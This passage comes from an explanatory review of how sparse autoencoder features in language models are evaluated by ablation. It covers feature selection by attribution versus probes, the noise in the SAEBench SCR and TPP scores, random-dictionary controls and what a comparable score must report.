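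A less compute-intensive check compares only what the two features add to the layer, without running the later layers. Its error is 1 + r² − 2rcρ, where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the similarity of the features' strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1 and c = 0.98, the error is 0.14 if ρ is 0.95 but 0.63 if ρ is 0.7. With the same limit of 0.25, this check wrongly predicted the result for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each combination, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on directions alone. It looks like a good way to screen matches before a full test.

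### Features chosen by their activity

Scores also depend on how researchers choose the features to ablate. In many studies, they choose the features whose activity correlates most strongly with the behaviour, but a feature can correlate with the behaviour without affecting the output. If two features are always equally strong and the later layers use only the second, both correlate perfectly with the output, but ablating the first doesn't change it.

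Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters by choosing up to ten features for each task in four models and ablating them together on new prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, features chosen by attribution, the gradient-based estimate of an ablation's effect, had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, by a rank test or by the coefficients of a linear probe. In GPT-2, the average effect was 0.467 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability for the attribution sets and 0.013 for the probe sets.

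A more elaborate measure of association, called FDFI, did better. Features chosen by attribution still had the larger effect in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the interval for the average difference included zero. Attribution is also designed to find features with large ablation effects, so this result is unsurprising. In practice, one SAE can appear to have more important features than another just because the researchers selected the features differently.

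Guo and colleagues also tried to predict whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the answer's probability. When the ablation had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing mainly because it reads only the final token. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, which counts as an error.

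### Are the ablation benchmarks reliable?

SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes two scores based on ablation. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) follows the experiment with professors and nurses by Marks and colleagues, and measures the share of accuracy lost to biased training data that the ablation restores. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) ablates the features that matter most to one classifier, and measures how much more this damages that classifier than it damages classifiers for related classes, on average.

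In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran both tests five times on the same Gemma-2-2B SAE, changing only the evaluation's random seed. Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, which made it possible to check whether better SAEs got better scores.

| | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.025 |
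| Standard deviation between runs | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Smallest reliable difference between two single runs | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Correlation with recovery of the known features, 10 ablated | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| The same, 500 ablated | −0.64 | 0.60 |

For TPP with ten features, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. SCR is less noisy but has other problems. With ten features ablated, a perfect SAE built from the known features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 ablated, better SAEs tended to score worse. TPP and SCR scores also fell during training when Chanin ablated 500 features, as if training had made the SAEs worse.

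The tests can detect some badly broken SAEs. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions among the features, SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, while three other SAEBench tests hardly changed. (Chanin used a smaller version of the tests, so the starting scores differ from those in the table.) The fall is much clearer for SCR, since TPP's normal score had a standard deviation of 0.029 in this experiment. Chanin advises against using either test. That seems right for ranking working SAEs, but SCR may still be useful for detecting serious faults.

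### Comparisons with random dictionaries

A random control shows how high a score can get without the learning it is supposed to measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that partly random SAEs matched trained ones at editing facts in Gemma-2-2B, scoring 0.73 against 0.72 for the trained SAEs. The edits copied feature strengths from one entity to another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan, so this was not an ablation test.

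The controls that scored 0.73 weren't fully random either. Each decoder direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction fell to 0.8. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a component of 0.6 perpendicular to its starting direction, which leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the score fell to 0.57–0.62. The encoder could still learn in both versions.

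Noël's ablations show a similar dependence on the control. Per unit of length removed, features from a trained SAE had 2.10 times the effect of features from an untrained one. The ratio was only 1.11, with an interval that included 1, when the control was an SAE whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Raising that minimum to 0.9 increased the ratio to 1.36. A claim that an SAE beats a random baseline therefore means little without a description of which parts of the baseline were random.

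### What a comparable score must state

Noël checked five published papers that ablated single features and found that one used a single hand-picked token, while the other four didn't state the position. Their authors may have controlled for it without saying so, but readers can't tell. A comparable score should come with:

- the tokens where the researcher measured it, how many there were per feature, and whether they included special tokens;
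- the replacement value and the treatment of the SAE's error term;
- the raw effect and the length of the vector removed;
- the method for choosing features and matching them between SAEs, with the share that had no match;
- the variation between training seeds and between repeated evaluations;
- the score of a random control, and which parts of that control could learn.

A few features with large effects can also dominate an average over features. In nine Gemma Scope SAEs, the top 5% of the sampled features accounted for 36–73% of the total effect. In one of Noël's comparisons between a trained SAE and a control, removing one of 240 features lowered the variance ratio from 42.1 to 7.2 but left the median ratio unchanged. The median is therefore safer, and researchers who report a mean should also report the mean without the few largest effects.
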